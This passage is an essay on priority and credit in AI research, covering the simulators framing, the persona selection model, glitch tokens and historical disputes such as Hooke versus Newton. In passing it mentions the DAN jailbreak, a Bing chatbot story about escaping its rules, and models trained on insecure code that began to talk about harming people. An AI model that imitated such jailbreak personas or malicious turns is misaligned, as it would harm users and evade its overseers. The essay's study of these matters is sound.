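*Simulators* contains much of the evidence that it was not the first to distinguish a model from its characters. It quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote shortly after GPT-3's release that the model resembled a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents, or an engine that could drive them. It also reports the writer Gwern's remark that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. An edit to the post names *Social Simulacra* as the first published work janus had seen that treats GPT as a simulator.

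Andreas takes his account of how beliefs and desires lead to intentions from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book, and the idea that speakers act on communicative intentions from Paul Grice's work in the 1960s. Neither was writing about language models, so they have priority for the theory of agents that Andreas uses, but not for applying it to them.

### Whether a framing can have priority

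A framing usually includes several things that someone could be first with, such as terms, distinctions and arguments. Publication dates settle who was first with a term or distinction, whether or not it is correct. By that standard, Chalmers published the distinction before janus, while janus can claim to have made "simulator" a category of AI alongside agents and oracles. The argument that predictive training gives a model no reason to steer its text is specific enough for a reader to check, and it would count as a contribution even if someone had already used the metaphor.

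Who was right first is harder to establish, because people disagree about what the framing claims. In a review of *Simulators*, a LessWrong user called its core thesis wrong. The objection relies on cases such as a web page that lists a number followed by its two prime factors. The writer probably started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model reads the number first, so it has to find the factors some other way. If "simulator" means something that works by re-enacting the process behind its data, language models often aren't simulators.

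Defenders replied that the review had misread the post. On their reading, the post describes a simulation of text, in which the text so far is the state of a small world and the model supplies the rule that moves it to the next state. This implies nothing about how the model computes that rule. It is a fair reading of the physics analogy, and the objection doesn't apply to it, but it makes the central claim nearly true by definition for any model that generates text one token at a time.

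More specific claims can turn out to be false without much harm to the framing. As evidence that a simulator can outperform the examples it learned from, janus cited the Decision Transformer, a model that learns to act by predicting recorded sequences of actions. janus said that it had matched the best results after training on random sequences. A commenter who had run such experiments reported that the model trained on random data reached only 4 percent of the performance it reached with expert data, but readers kept using the word "simulator".

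I think priority for a framing is real but worth less than priority for a method, since several people often have the idea already and the date shows only who wrote it down first. Most of the credit is for making other people see the idea. One LessWrong reviewer found janus's post on simulators obvious at first, but later decided that having a name for what they already knew made a great difference. In a review of their own post, janus similarly wrote that it mostly says obvious things and helped by pointing them out and supplying words for them. Shanahan's group deserve the same kind of credit for bringing the idea to readers of *Nature*, most of whom would never have read LessWrong.

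### The persona selection model

In February 2026, three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah, gave the idea another name in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, while it learns to predict text. According to their proposal, later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. This offers an answer to a question that janus and Shanahan's group had left open, about how fine-tuning changes the picture.

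Marks and colleagues also use it to predict the effect of a training example. They ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character slips a security hole into code half the time, and a decent one does so by accident 1 percent of the time. One example of insecure code then raises the chance of malice to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 percent. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, and both characters were equally likely to comply, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

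Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but its results are consistent with it. Betley and others found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code also began to talk about harming people. Other researchers found that this did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues use these findings as evidence, but credit for them belongs mainly to the people who ran the experiments. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their own account is, and in particular whether the underlying model might have aims apart from the Assistant's.

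Anthropic's article on the persona selection model credits earlier work carefully, as one might expect from a paper Olah co-wrote. It claims "no originality" for the ideas, cites six earlier works, including ones by Andreas, janus and Shanahan's group, and says that one of its aims is to "articulate and name the idea". The history of the logit lens suggests that the name may matter more for credit than the disclaimer. One forum introduction to the persona selection model already recommends three works for further reading: *Simulators*, a 2025 essay by nostalgebraist, and Anthropic's article. It leaves out the academic papers by Andreas and Shanahan's group, although Anthropic's article cites both.

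## Credit for finding an oddity: glitch tokens

People can earn credit for noticing that a model does something strange, even without a method or theory. In the first week of February 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) reported on LessWrong that OpenAI's models could not repeat certain short strings. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Researchers now call such strings glitch tokens, and academics have since explained and counted them.

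### How a vocabulary gets tokens that a model never sees

Developers set a model's vocabulary before training. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and keeps joining the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample contains the word "low" five times and the username "xyz" eight times, the procedure joins x and y, then xy and z, then l and o, then lo and w. This adds the tokens "xy", "xyz", "lo" and "low".

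If the developers then train the model on text without that username, "xyz" never appears in training. "xy" probably doesn't either, and wouldn't even if the username were still there, because the tokenizer would use the longer token. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which GPT-3 shares, contains both kinds. " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090, and its leftover fragment " TheNitrome" is token 42,089.

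For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding, which it looks up when the token appears in its input. Training does little to adjust the embedding of a token that never appears in the training data. If a user later types that token, the model has to process an embedding it wasn't trained to use.

### How Rumbelow and Watkins found them

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens while studying something else at MATS, the training programme that also produced the refusal post. They wanted to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen output, which works only if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings. To explore this, they sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each one, and the same few odd strings kept coming up.

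They first guessed that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, which was wrong, and then that they lay closest to the average of all the embeddings. The second guess was right for GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, where " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from the average and a typical token was 1.00 away. But *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), a follow-up posted on 6 February, reported that the odd tokens in GPT-2 XL tended to be as far from the average as possible.

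They found little about the strings online, so they asked ChatGPT and discovered that it couldn't repeat them. They then tried twelve wordings of the same request on a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It claimed not to have heard, repeated a different word, spelled out something unrelated, or insulted them. One reply was "You are a banana." They had set the model to choose its most likely next token every time, which should always produce the same answer to the same prompt, but with these tokens its answers often varied.

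Next they put all 50,257 tokens through a prompt of this kind, which left a few thousand suspects. Asking ChatGPT to repeat the suspects in lists of 50 reduced them to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused", such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

In a later test, after three worked examples, GPT-J repeated 17 of 85 odd tokens but all of 100 random English words and all of 100 nonsense strings, which shows that unfamiliar text was not the problem. The tokenizer would normally split a nonsense string into pieces that the model has seen many times.

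### The explanation in the post and its comments

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested a "possible, partial" explanation in the post, that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from web text but trained the models on a more carefully chosen selection. Tokens from online shops' databases, game logs and Reddit might have had very little part in training. They admitted they had no good argument for why such tokens would gather near the average.

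A long comment under the post supplied much of the missing detail. A model can use separate grids of numbers to read tokens (the input embeddings) and to score possible next tokens. If a token never appears in training, its input embedding hardly changes, but the model learns never to predict it, which changes the token's numbers in the second grid. GPT-2 uses a single grid for both jobs, so learning not to predict a token also changes how the model reads it. The commenter believed that GPT-3 had separate grids and that the clustering results would therefore not carry over to it.

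Another commenter traced several of the strings to a leaderboard of usernames from a Reddit forum where people count upwards one number at a time. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) later noted that one of these users, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts there. The names presumably appeared many times in the sample used to build the vocabulary, but OpenAI seems to have left most of the counting posts out of the training text.

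### What the academic papers added

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a way of detecting the tokens. The two researchers, from the AI company Cohere, start with tokens that a model almost certainly never saw, such as unused placeholders, and average their rows in the scoring grid to get u. For a token whose row is e, they compute:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| × |u|)

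If u is (−2, 0), a token with the row (−3, 0.4) has a cosine distance of 0.01 from u and is a suspect. An ordinary word with the row (1, 2) has a distance of 1.45. For models with a separate input grid, the method uses the length of the input embedding instead, because the usual penalty on large weights shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens towards zero.

They then test the most suspicious 2 percent with three repetitive prompts that would make a model repeat almost any normal token. A token is confirmed as a glitch token if the model never gives it a probability of at least 1 percent.

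Land and Bartolo also checked the method on OLMo, an open model whose training text they could examine. Their measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. They confirmed 175 tokens by testing only the top 2 percent of the vocabulary and 191 by testing almost all of it, so the shortcut missed few.

| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Confirmed, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
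| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | Extended from OpenAI's later vocabulary | 556 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from OpenAI's later vocabulary | 2,450 of 2,966 |

The first four rows are good evidence for the post's explanation. GPT-J and OLMo each reused another model's vocabulary but were trained on different text, and each had many more bad tokens than the original model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as a bad token only for GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary, and not for GPT-2 itself. But the counts also depend on the model. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed bad tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, although they share a vocabulary.

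A month earlier, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a much broader definition in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 tokens. They sorted the glitch tokens into five types, such as joined words and strings of punctuation, and the models' responses into another five types. Their tool, GlitchHunter, searches clusters of embeddings and takes about 80 percent less time than testing every token.

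The two papers measure different things. Li and colleagues include "wurden", a common German word that one model repeated as "werden", and estimate that glitch tokens make up more than 2 percent of the text in three datasets of instructions and chats. Tokens that common can't all be absent from the models' training data. Li and colleagues found 1,070 glitch tokens shared by the two Llama 2 chat models, while Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 for the 7B base model. Li's figure includes tokens that a model handles badly for any reason, including models' well-known difficulty with counting letters.

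### What the papers credit to the post

Land and Bartolo mention " SolidGoldMagikarp" in their first sentence and use "Magikarp" in their title. They cite the original post, its third part and another forum post for identifying such tokens, and claim the first reliable automatic method that works across many models. This division of credit is fair. They cite a 2024 paper for the term "glitch tokens", although Watkins and Rumbelow had used it in the title of their third part on 14 February 2023.

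Li and colleagues describe five forum posts in their related-work section, but their reference list gives only titles, links and access dates, so the names Rumbelow and Watkins don't appear in it. They also call the clustering of glitch tokens "one of our key findings", though in their related-work section they credit the first post with noticing it. The new part is the tool that uses the clustering.

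### Earlier remarks by academics

Academics had published the main parts of the explanation before 2023. Land and Bartolo cite a 2020 paper by Bostrom and Durrett showing that byte-pair encoding leaves behind "junk" fragments, and a 2021 paper by Biś and others on how training pushes the rows a model uses to score tokens in a common direction. Someone who combined the two could have worked out that tokens unseen in training exist and resemble one another inside the model, but it would have been much harder to predict that a chatbot would respond to them with insults.

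Some readers of the post thought the effects were already well understood. One relayed a colleague's suggestion that the clustering was an instance of "hubness", a known tendency in high-dimensional data for a few points to be the nearest neighbours of many others. This may explain why the same tokens kept turning up, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT's answers.

The post's other contribution, a method for generating prompts, had the clearest academic precedent. The post presented the method as new, but commenters pointed to a 2019 paper on "universal adversarial triggers", in which researchers had already searched for inputs that force a model to give a certain output. Most of the later attention went to the tokens, which were an accidental discovery.

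### The Waluigi effect

The Waluigi effect is the claim that training a chatbot to have a good property makes it easier to get the chatbot to show the opposite. It is named after a Nintendo character who is Luigi's nasty counterpart. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page lists most jailbreaks as examples, including DAN, along with a story that Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about a version of itself that wanted to be free of its rules.

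Know Your Meme, a website about internet memes, has the clearest chronology. According to its page *waluigi effect artificial intelligence*, janus, tweeting as @repligate, used the phrase "Waluigi effect" on 20 February 2023 and described DAN the next day as a "shadow-self" of ChatGPT. Cleo Nardo's LessWrong article, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, followed on 2 March. In it, Nardo thanks janus for comments, offers a mechanistic explanation, and expects the article to be "folklorish to some readers, and profoundly novel to others". On this record, janus was the first to use the name, and Nardo was probably the first to give the full explanation. Many users had seen the behaviour itself.

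Some academics were reading Nardo at the time, since Shanahan's group cited Nardo in their role-play preprint.

Nardo's Waluigi claim is harder to confirm than the one about glitch tokens. Suppose 100 fixed prompts make a chatbot rude 5 times before its developers train it to be polite. Getting 12 rude replies from the same prompts afterwards would support the effect, and getting only one would count against it. A critic argued in *thoughts on the waluigi effect* that the effect should not occur for simple properties when both they and their opposites are already common in the training data. The 2025 results on insecure code don't settle the matter, because those researchers trained models on bad behaviour, whereas Nardo's claim is about training on good behaviour. I would not credit the Waluigi post with predicting them.

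### Noticing, explaining and measuring

Noticing an oddity earns priority if the report is specific enough for others to see the same thing. Rumbelow and Watkins published the tokens, their vocabulary numbers and the wording of their prompts. These details mattered because OpenAI appears to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February, after which nobody could have made the same discovery there.

A Twitter thread dated 2 February, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), mentioned the best-known token slightly before the post did. Somebody in the thread credited the user @nabla_theta with " SolidGoldMagikarp" and invited people to try to get GPT-3 to repeat it. One reply described using such tokens to work out which base model a chatbot came from. The thread has priority for that string, but the post has priority for the whole class, which it identified by testing the entire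 vocabulary after about two months of work. An earlier LessWrong post had also explored GPT-2's embeddings, and a commenter who linked to it suggested that the crowded spot was a sort of wastebasket for tokens that were of no use to the model.

I agree with a LessWrong reviewer that calling glitch tokens unsurprising once someone has explained them "smacks of hindsight bias", since the relevant academic papers had been available for about two years and nobody seems to have used them to look for such tokens. Even if noticing them was mostly luck, that doesn't remove priority, though it is a reason to give more credit for the systematic search than for the first sighting.

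Credit for the explanation is shared more widely. The post contained the right guess, a commenter worked out much of the mechanism, and Land and Bartolo confirmed the link to training frequency on a model whose data they could examine. They cite the post but not the comment, so only people who read the comments will know to credit the commenter. Credit for measurement is split between the post, which has the first count for one vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo, who made the first reliable comparison across many.

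### Citations in 2025 and 2026

Forum writers have kept linking to *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, in a January 2025 post about odd tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a September 2025 post about OpenAI's open models, and a June 2026 comment. Willison (2025) recommended the DeepSeek post as a "fun exploration" and described its simple test, which is still to ask the model to repeat a string.

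Academics now have their own literature to cite. *GlitchPatch* (2026), on repairing glitch tokens without retraining the model, cites peer-reviewed papers from 2024 and 2026 on detecting them. As more such papers appear, authors will have less need to cite a forum post for a definition or a method.

A change of name may also make the post's citations harder to find. Rumbelow also appears on the MATS website as Jessica Cooper, so the site credits *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* to Cooper and Watkins, with 18 citations. Land and Bartolo cite the post under Rumbelow's name, and Li's paper cites it without an author.

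## Whether a sketched idea has priority over a later demonstrated method

Rumbelow and Watkins noticed glitch tokens and also tested a whole vocabulary for them. In other cases, one person or group published an idea and another demonstrated it. Mikulik described an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, and Langosco's group trained one two years later. Conjecture had shown clear success with sparse autoencoders only on toy data when two other groups made them work on language models.

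The argument for putting the sketch first goes like this:

1. Priority belongs to whoever first makes new knowledge public.
2. A clear sketch makes new knowledge public.
3. So a clear sketch has priority over a later demonstration of the same idea.

People who favour the demonstration argue as follows:

1. An untested idea is not yet knowledge.
2. Ideas are plentiful, and testing them is expensive.
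3. So credit belongs to whoever showed that the idea works.

Strictly, the conclusions are compatible, because one is about priority and the other about credit. But the premises conflict over whether an untested idea counts as knowledge. That depends partly on what the sketch contains. If Hale posts a procedure that might detect when a language model is guessing, readers learn a new procedure, but neither Hale nor the readers learn whether it works.

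### Hooke's guess and Newton's proof

Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society, complained in 1686 that Isaac Newton had taken from him the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He did not claim credit for proving what orbits such a force produces. In 1674 he had published the idea that celestial bodies attract each other more strongly the closer they are, but admitted that he hadn't yet established by how much. He sent Newton the inverse-square rule in a private letter in January 1680 and called it a supposition.

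By then the inverse-square law was a fairly easy guess. Christiaan Huygens had published theorems in 1673 which imply that the force needed to keep a body moving in a circle of radius r, with period T, is proportional to r/T². According to Kepler's third law, T² is proportional to r³ for the planets, so the force is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². A planet four times as far from the Sun as another takes eight times as long to go round, so the force on each kilogram is 4/64, or one sixteenth, as strong. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell names Christopher Wren, Hooke and Edmond Halley among those who had got this far.

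Newton answered in a letter to Halley of 20 June 1686, which the Newton Project has transcribed. He wrote that Kepler knew planetary orbits were oval and guessed that they were ellipses. Hooke likewise knew at most that the inverse-square rule was roughly right at great distances, and guessed that it was exact. Newton had proved both, so he claimed as much right to the rule as to the ellipse. He also pointed out that Bullialdus, a French astronomer, had stated the rule long before Hooke. He complained that mathematicians who did all the work were treated as "nothing but dry calculators & drudges" while someone who merely laid claim to the invention got all the credit for it.

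Newton's best point was that Hooke had guessed wrong about part of the rule. Hooke thought the inverse-square rule held all the way down to the Earth's centre, which would make gravity halfway down four times as strong as at the surface. Newton proved that inside a uniform sphere gravity falls in proportion to the distance from the centre, so halfway down it would be half as strong. His proof therefore both confirmed Hooke's guess and established where it held, which nobody could have known from Hooke's letter alone.

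Newton was less strict about his own guesses. He cited a private paper more than fifteen years old, which is good evidence that he hadn't needed Hooke but doesn't give him priority. He also cited a hypothesis about light that he had sent to the Royal Society in 1675. In his view it implied the inverse-square rule, although he had left the rule out "for brevities sake". By this standard, Hooke's explicit statement would have deserved much more credit than Newton gave it.

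About three weeks later Newton wrote to Halley again, in a letter also in the Newton Project. He regretted the angry postscript to his first letter and admitted that Hooke's letters had "occasioned" his method for working out the shapes of orbits. He proposed to end the dispute with a note in the *Principia*. In the printed note, he wrote that Wren, Hooke and Halley had each observed that the rule applies to the celestial bodies, but he did not mention the debt to Hooke that he had admitted to Halley.

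According to *Hooke's Memorandum on the development of orbital dynamics*, Newton apparently removed many references to Hooke from drafts of the *Principia* after hearing of the complaint. In the preface to the 1713 edition, quoted in Edward Worth Library's *Newton and Hooke*, the editor Roger Cotes conceded that others had "suspected or imagined" that all bodies have gravity, but called Newton the only one able to demonstrate it. The 1726 edition dropped even this concession.

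### Patrick Matthew's appendix

Hooke's guess was short and partly wrong, so it is easy to dismiss. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit and timber grower, published a much better sketch in an 1831 book about growing trees for warships. According to the blog post *Patrick Matthew* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), 29 sentences in the book's 28-page appendix set out something strikingly similar to natural selection, 28 years before Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

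Patrick Matthew, in *Nature's law of selection* (April 1860), a letter to the *Gardeners' Chronicle*, claimed priority and reprinted long extracts from his earlier work. In them he argued that living things produce far more offspring than can survive, in many cases a thousand times more. The individuals best suited to their circumstances survive and reproduce, and their offspring tend to resemble them. A breed therefore changes when its circumstances do, and descendants of the same parents might eventually become separate species that can't interbreed. Matthew also advised nurserymen to use seed from the largest and healthiest trees. They were gathering it from small trees that seeded early, because it was easy to collect, and this produced weak plantations.

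Charles Darwin apologised within weeks in *To Gardeners' Chronicle*. He acknowledged that Matthew had anticipated him "by many years" and said he had been entirely ignorant of the book, which he thought would surprise nobody given its subject and how briefly Matthew had put his views. In a private letter to the geologist Charles Lyell, he called Matthew's account "a complete but not developed anticipation" (Epsilon's *To Charles Lyell*). In the historical sketch included in the *Origin* from its third edition (Darwin Online), Darwin wrote that Matthew had given "precisely the same view", but in scattered passages of an appendix to a book on a different subject.

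An article on Victorian Web disputes that Matthew and Darwin held the same view. It argues that Matthew proposed no theory of evolution, only that nature removes the weaker members of a species, and relies on a letter in which he said that selection "only chooses from amongst the created". The 1831 extracts count against this, since they describe one stock branching into several species. But they also describe floods that nearly emptied the world between epochs, and they leave open whether an animal's will can shape its body. Without Darwin's book to help pick out the important sentences, a reader in 1831 could easily have taken the floods for the main idea.

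Matthew's second letter, *The origin of species*, supports the other side. He wrote in May that Darwin seemed "to have more merit in the discovery", because Darwin had worked slowly from fact to fact, while he himself had seen the law at a glance. He thought it was an axiom that only needed pointing out. If it had been an axiom, pointing it out in 1831 would have been enough.

Some readers could have used what Matthew wrote. The gardening writer John Loudon reviewed the book in 1832 and understood the point about species, according to the blog Histories of Ecology (2015). Matthew said that a professor had also read it but dared not teach such views. But a clear statement seems to have changed very little without the evidence. Even after the Linnean Society heard papers by Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace in 1858, little happened until the *Origin* appeared a year later.

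Sutton and Griffiths go further and argue that Darwin took the theory from Matthew. Part of their evidence is that naturalists Darwin knew had cited Matthew's book. These citations show that Darwin might have heard of the book, but not that he did, and the claim remains contested.

Matthew wasn't the first to sketch natural selection either. The Wallace Fund's *Did Patrick Matthew independently discover natural selection?* (2016) mentions that William Wells discussed it in 1818 and James Hutton proposed it in 1794. Someone who takes credit away from Darwin because an earlier sketch exists can't consistently give that credit to Matthew for his 1831 sketch.

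Charles Darwin's son Francis made the demonstration argument in *Rustic Sounds* (1917), where he wrote that "in science the credit goes to the man who convinces the world". He compared having an idea first to finding a grain of a new crop, and gave the credit to the person who sows it, harvests it and feeds people with it. He was defending Weismann's credit for an idea about heredity that Francis Galton had published first, as Weismann himself acknowledged. But convincing the world is different from showing that an idea works, because it also takes reputation, contacts and luck.

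The philosopher David Hull, whom Histories of Ecology quotes at length, noticed that historians apply such rules unevenly. They excuse the neglect of Matthew because he published briefly, in an odd place, and never followed it up. Hull replied that the same excuses apply to many forerunners who later got credit. Gregor Mendel's 1865 paper on heredity started no revolution when it came out, yet the genetics that developed after 1900 took his name. Hull thought this happened because Mendel's paper was a careful exposition, not a vague sketch, and because two junior rediscoverers preferred Mendel's name to that of their more powerful rival, Hugo de Vries.

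### Vague sketches and lucky ones

Galton gave some support to the premise that ideas are plentiful when he wrote in *English Men of Science* (1874) that "vague and imperfect ideas" drift through conversation and literature until somebody sees them clearly. Vague ideas are easy to come up with, partly because they are hard to get wrong. For example, the idea that "models probably look different inside when they are guessing" would fit dozens of later papers, so it can't have priority over any of their methods.

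Specific sketches have a different problem because people find them after they know the answer. Suppose 50 people each post one specific guess about how to detect guessing, and each guess has an independent 10 percent chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent, so whichever method works, somebody will probably be able to point to a post. One person who posts ten such guesses has a 65 percent chance of being right at least once without any special insight, so flag-planting would be rewarded. A fair comparison looks beyond the successful post to the author's other guesses, and uses the post's original text.

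Good ideas can be scarce even when ideas are plentiful. If each test takes 100 hours and one idea in ten works, finding a working method takes 1,000 hours on average. If half of one author's sketches work, finding a working method among them takes only 200 hours on average. By choosing well, the author saves testers an average of 800 hours per success, which deserves some credit even if the sketches took an afternoon to write.

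### Schmidhuber and Goodfellow

Machine learning's best-known argument of this kind is about generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into data such as an image. A second, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is real or came from the generator. The two train against each other until, ideally, the discriminator can't distinguish real images from generated ones.

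Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has said for years that this is a version of his own work from the early 1990s. He has made similar claims about other ideas, including the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In his 1990 work on artificial curiosity, two networks also have opposing aims:

| | Artificial curiosity, 1990 | GAN, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| The first network produces | An action | An image |
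| The second network predicts | What the action will lead to | Whether the image is real |
| The first network gains when | The second predicts badly | The second predicts badly |
| Purpose | Make an agent explore | Produce images like those in a dataset |

He also points to predictability minimization, from about the same time. In that method, one network describes its input with several numbers, while a second network learns to predict each number from the others. The first network learns to make the numbers unpredictable, so that each carries separate information.

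Goodfellow's reply on predictability minimization is in the GAN paper, which lists three differences between the methods. First, the contest between networks is the whole training method in a GAN but was added to another task in the older work. Second, the discriminator in a GAN receives a rich object such as an image from the generator, while the older networks compete over a single number. Third, the paper describes a GAN as a game in which one side maximizes what the other minimizes, and predictability minimization as an ordinary minimization problem. Schmidhuber disputed the third point in a 2020 article, arguing that the older method is also such a game and that GANs are a special case of curiosity in which the only "effect" of an output is whether it belongs to a given set.

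The table suggests a fair way to divide the credit. Schmidhuber has a strong claim to have trained neural networks against each other long before 2014, and his early work was more than a sketch because it included small experiments. But someone who wanted to generate faces in 1991 would have needed the further idea of treating whether an image belongs to a collection of photographs as the world's response to an action. Goodfellow's group took that step, which is obvious now because GANs exist, and showed that the resulting method could generate handwritten digits and faces.

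The closest thing to a forum post in the history of GANs is a 2010 blog post by Olli Niemitalo, which rarely comes up in the priority dispute. He described how one network could fill in missing data while a second tried to tell the result from the original. He never built the system, and his generator had no random input, so it would always fill a given gap the same way. He has a good claim to priority for the idea of a GAN-like method that fills gaps, but not for showing that it worked.

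### What each rule would encourage

If only demonstrations earned credit, researchers with large budgets could take ideas from those without. For example, a student with no computing budget might post a usable method, and a laboratory with thousands of chips might test it within days and publish it as new. The student would then have a reason to keep the next idea private, and other researchers would never see it.

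The opposite rule would let people claim results without doing the work. In 1684 Hooke told Wren and Halley that he could derive the planets' motions from the inverse-square law, but would keep the proof secret for a while so that others would value it after trying and failing to find it. He never produced an adequate proof. Granting priority for announcing a proof would have rewarded him anyway, and might have discouraged Newton from spending two years on the *Principia*.

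Strevens's defence of the priority rule doesn't settle this, because it assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as making the discovery.

### Conception, practice and enablement in patent law

Patent lawyers had to separate these stages long ago, because a court has to decide who owns an invention. They use three terms:

- Conception is a definite and complete idea of the invention, as it will work in practice, in the inventor's mind.
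- Reduction to practice normally means building the invention and showing that it works for its purpose. US law also accepts a patent application that describes it fully, which lawyers call constructive reduction to practice.
- Enablement means that the description would let a skilled person make and use the invention without undue experimentation.

Until March 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent, whereas it now favours the first inventor to file. Under the old rule, the first person to reduce an invention to practice usually won. But someone who had conceived it first could still win by working on it with reasonable diligence from before the rival's conception. For example, if Ada conceived a device in January and worked on it steadily until she finished in December, she could beat Ben, who conceived it in June and finished in August.

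Enablement carries over to research very well, and it is close to the condition that a publication be complete enough to use. It partly supports each side. A published description can block a later patent even if nobody ever built the thing, provided that a skilled reader could have, so a sketcher doesn't need to demonstrate the idea under patent law. But sketchers can claim only what they have enabled. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a company's claim to every antibody that did a certain job, because the company had given the exact make-up of only 26 and left the rest to trial and error. By analogy, Matthew could claim natural selection in outline but not what Darwin worked out from it about islands, fossils or embryos.

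Other parts of patent law carry over badly. The old American rule rewarded private conception, which would give Newton's unpublished papers priority over anything Hooke printed. Patents also need a single owner or a fixed group of owners, because they let the owner stop others from using the invention. Citations don't restrict use, so authors can share credit between several works. And patents cover things people can make or do, while many of the disputes here are about claims that may be false. Describing a method well enough to use is a large part of inventing it, but describing a claim clearly, such as "one direction controls refusal", does much less to establish that it's true.

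### Citing each work for what it did

A middle position is to cite the sketch for the idea and the demonstration for the evidence. Histories of Ecology proposes this split for natural selection, giving Matthew priority for the formulation and Darwin credit for the impact. Newton's note naming Wren, Hooke and Halley was an early attempt at such a split.

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) is a useful model. Many journals ask authors to say which of its fourteen roles each of them played. "Conceptualization" covers ideas and aims, "investigation" covers doing the experiments, and "validation" covers checking that results hold up. CRediT applies only to contributors to a single paper, but we can also ask who played which role across a series of works by different people. For natural selection, Matthew did conceptualization, and Darwin later did it again independently, along with nearly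 all the investigation.

A list of roles has difficulties too. The demonstrators usually write the sentence that credits the sketch, and they can make the credit as small as they like, as Newton did in his drafts. They can also describe the earlier work inaccurately, as Schmidhuber says the GAN paper does in its third difference. It isn't clear how far back the list should go, although it could sensibly stop at works that the authors used or that a reader could have used to get the same method. The list also doesn't rank the roles, so it won't settle who gets a prize, a job or the name.

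I don't think any of these is a good reason to go back to a single winner. A biased sentence about an earlier work is easier to correct than a missing one, because readers can compare it with the original.

### Three sentences about Hale

In the invented case, Hale posted his comparison of a question with a reworded version seven months before Moreau and Sato released their much larger, independent tests. They would write a different sentence under each view.

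| View | Sentence in the preprint |
|---|---|
| The sketch has priority | "We evaluate the method that Hale (2023) introduced for detecting when a language model is guessing." |
| Credit belongs to the demonstration | "We introduce a method for detecting when a language model is guessing; Hale (2023) speculated about a similar comparison." |
| Cite each for what it did | "Hale (2023) proposed this comparison for language models and tried it on three questions; we developed it independently and test it on six models." |

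The first sentence is unfair to Moreau and Sato because it suggests that they got the method from Hale. The second is unfair to Hale, who gave a procedure that anyone could run and also tried it. The third is only a few words longer than the second, and a reader can check every part of it.

If Hale had written only that a model's activations probably look unusual when it is guessing, the appropriate sentence under the third view would be weaker, such as "Hale (2023) suggested that activations might reveal guessing". The sketch argument would then fail, because the post wouldn't contain the comparison.

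All three sentences still omit Brandt. On the third view, the preprint should add that "Brandt (2018) had used it to find translation errors." The sketch argument would also require naming her, for the same reason that it would credit Hutton before Matthew.
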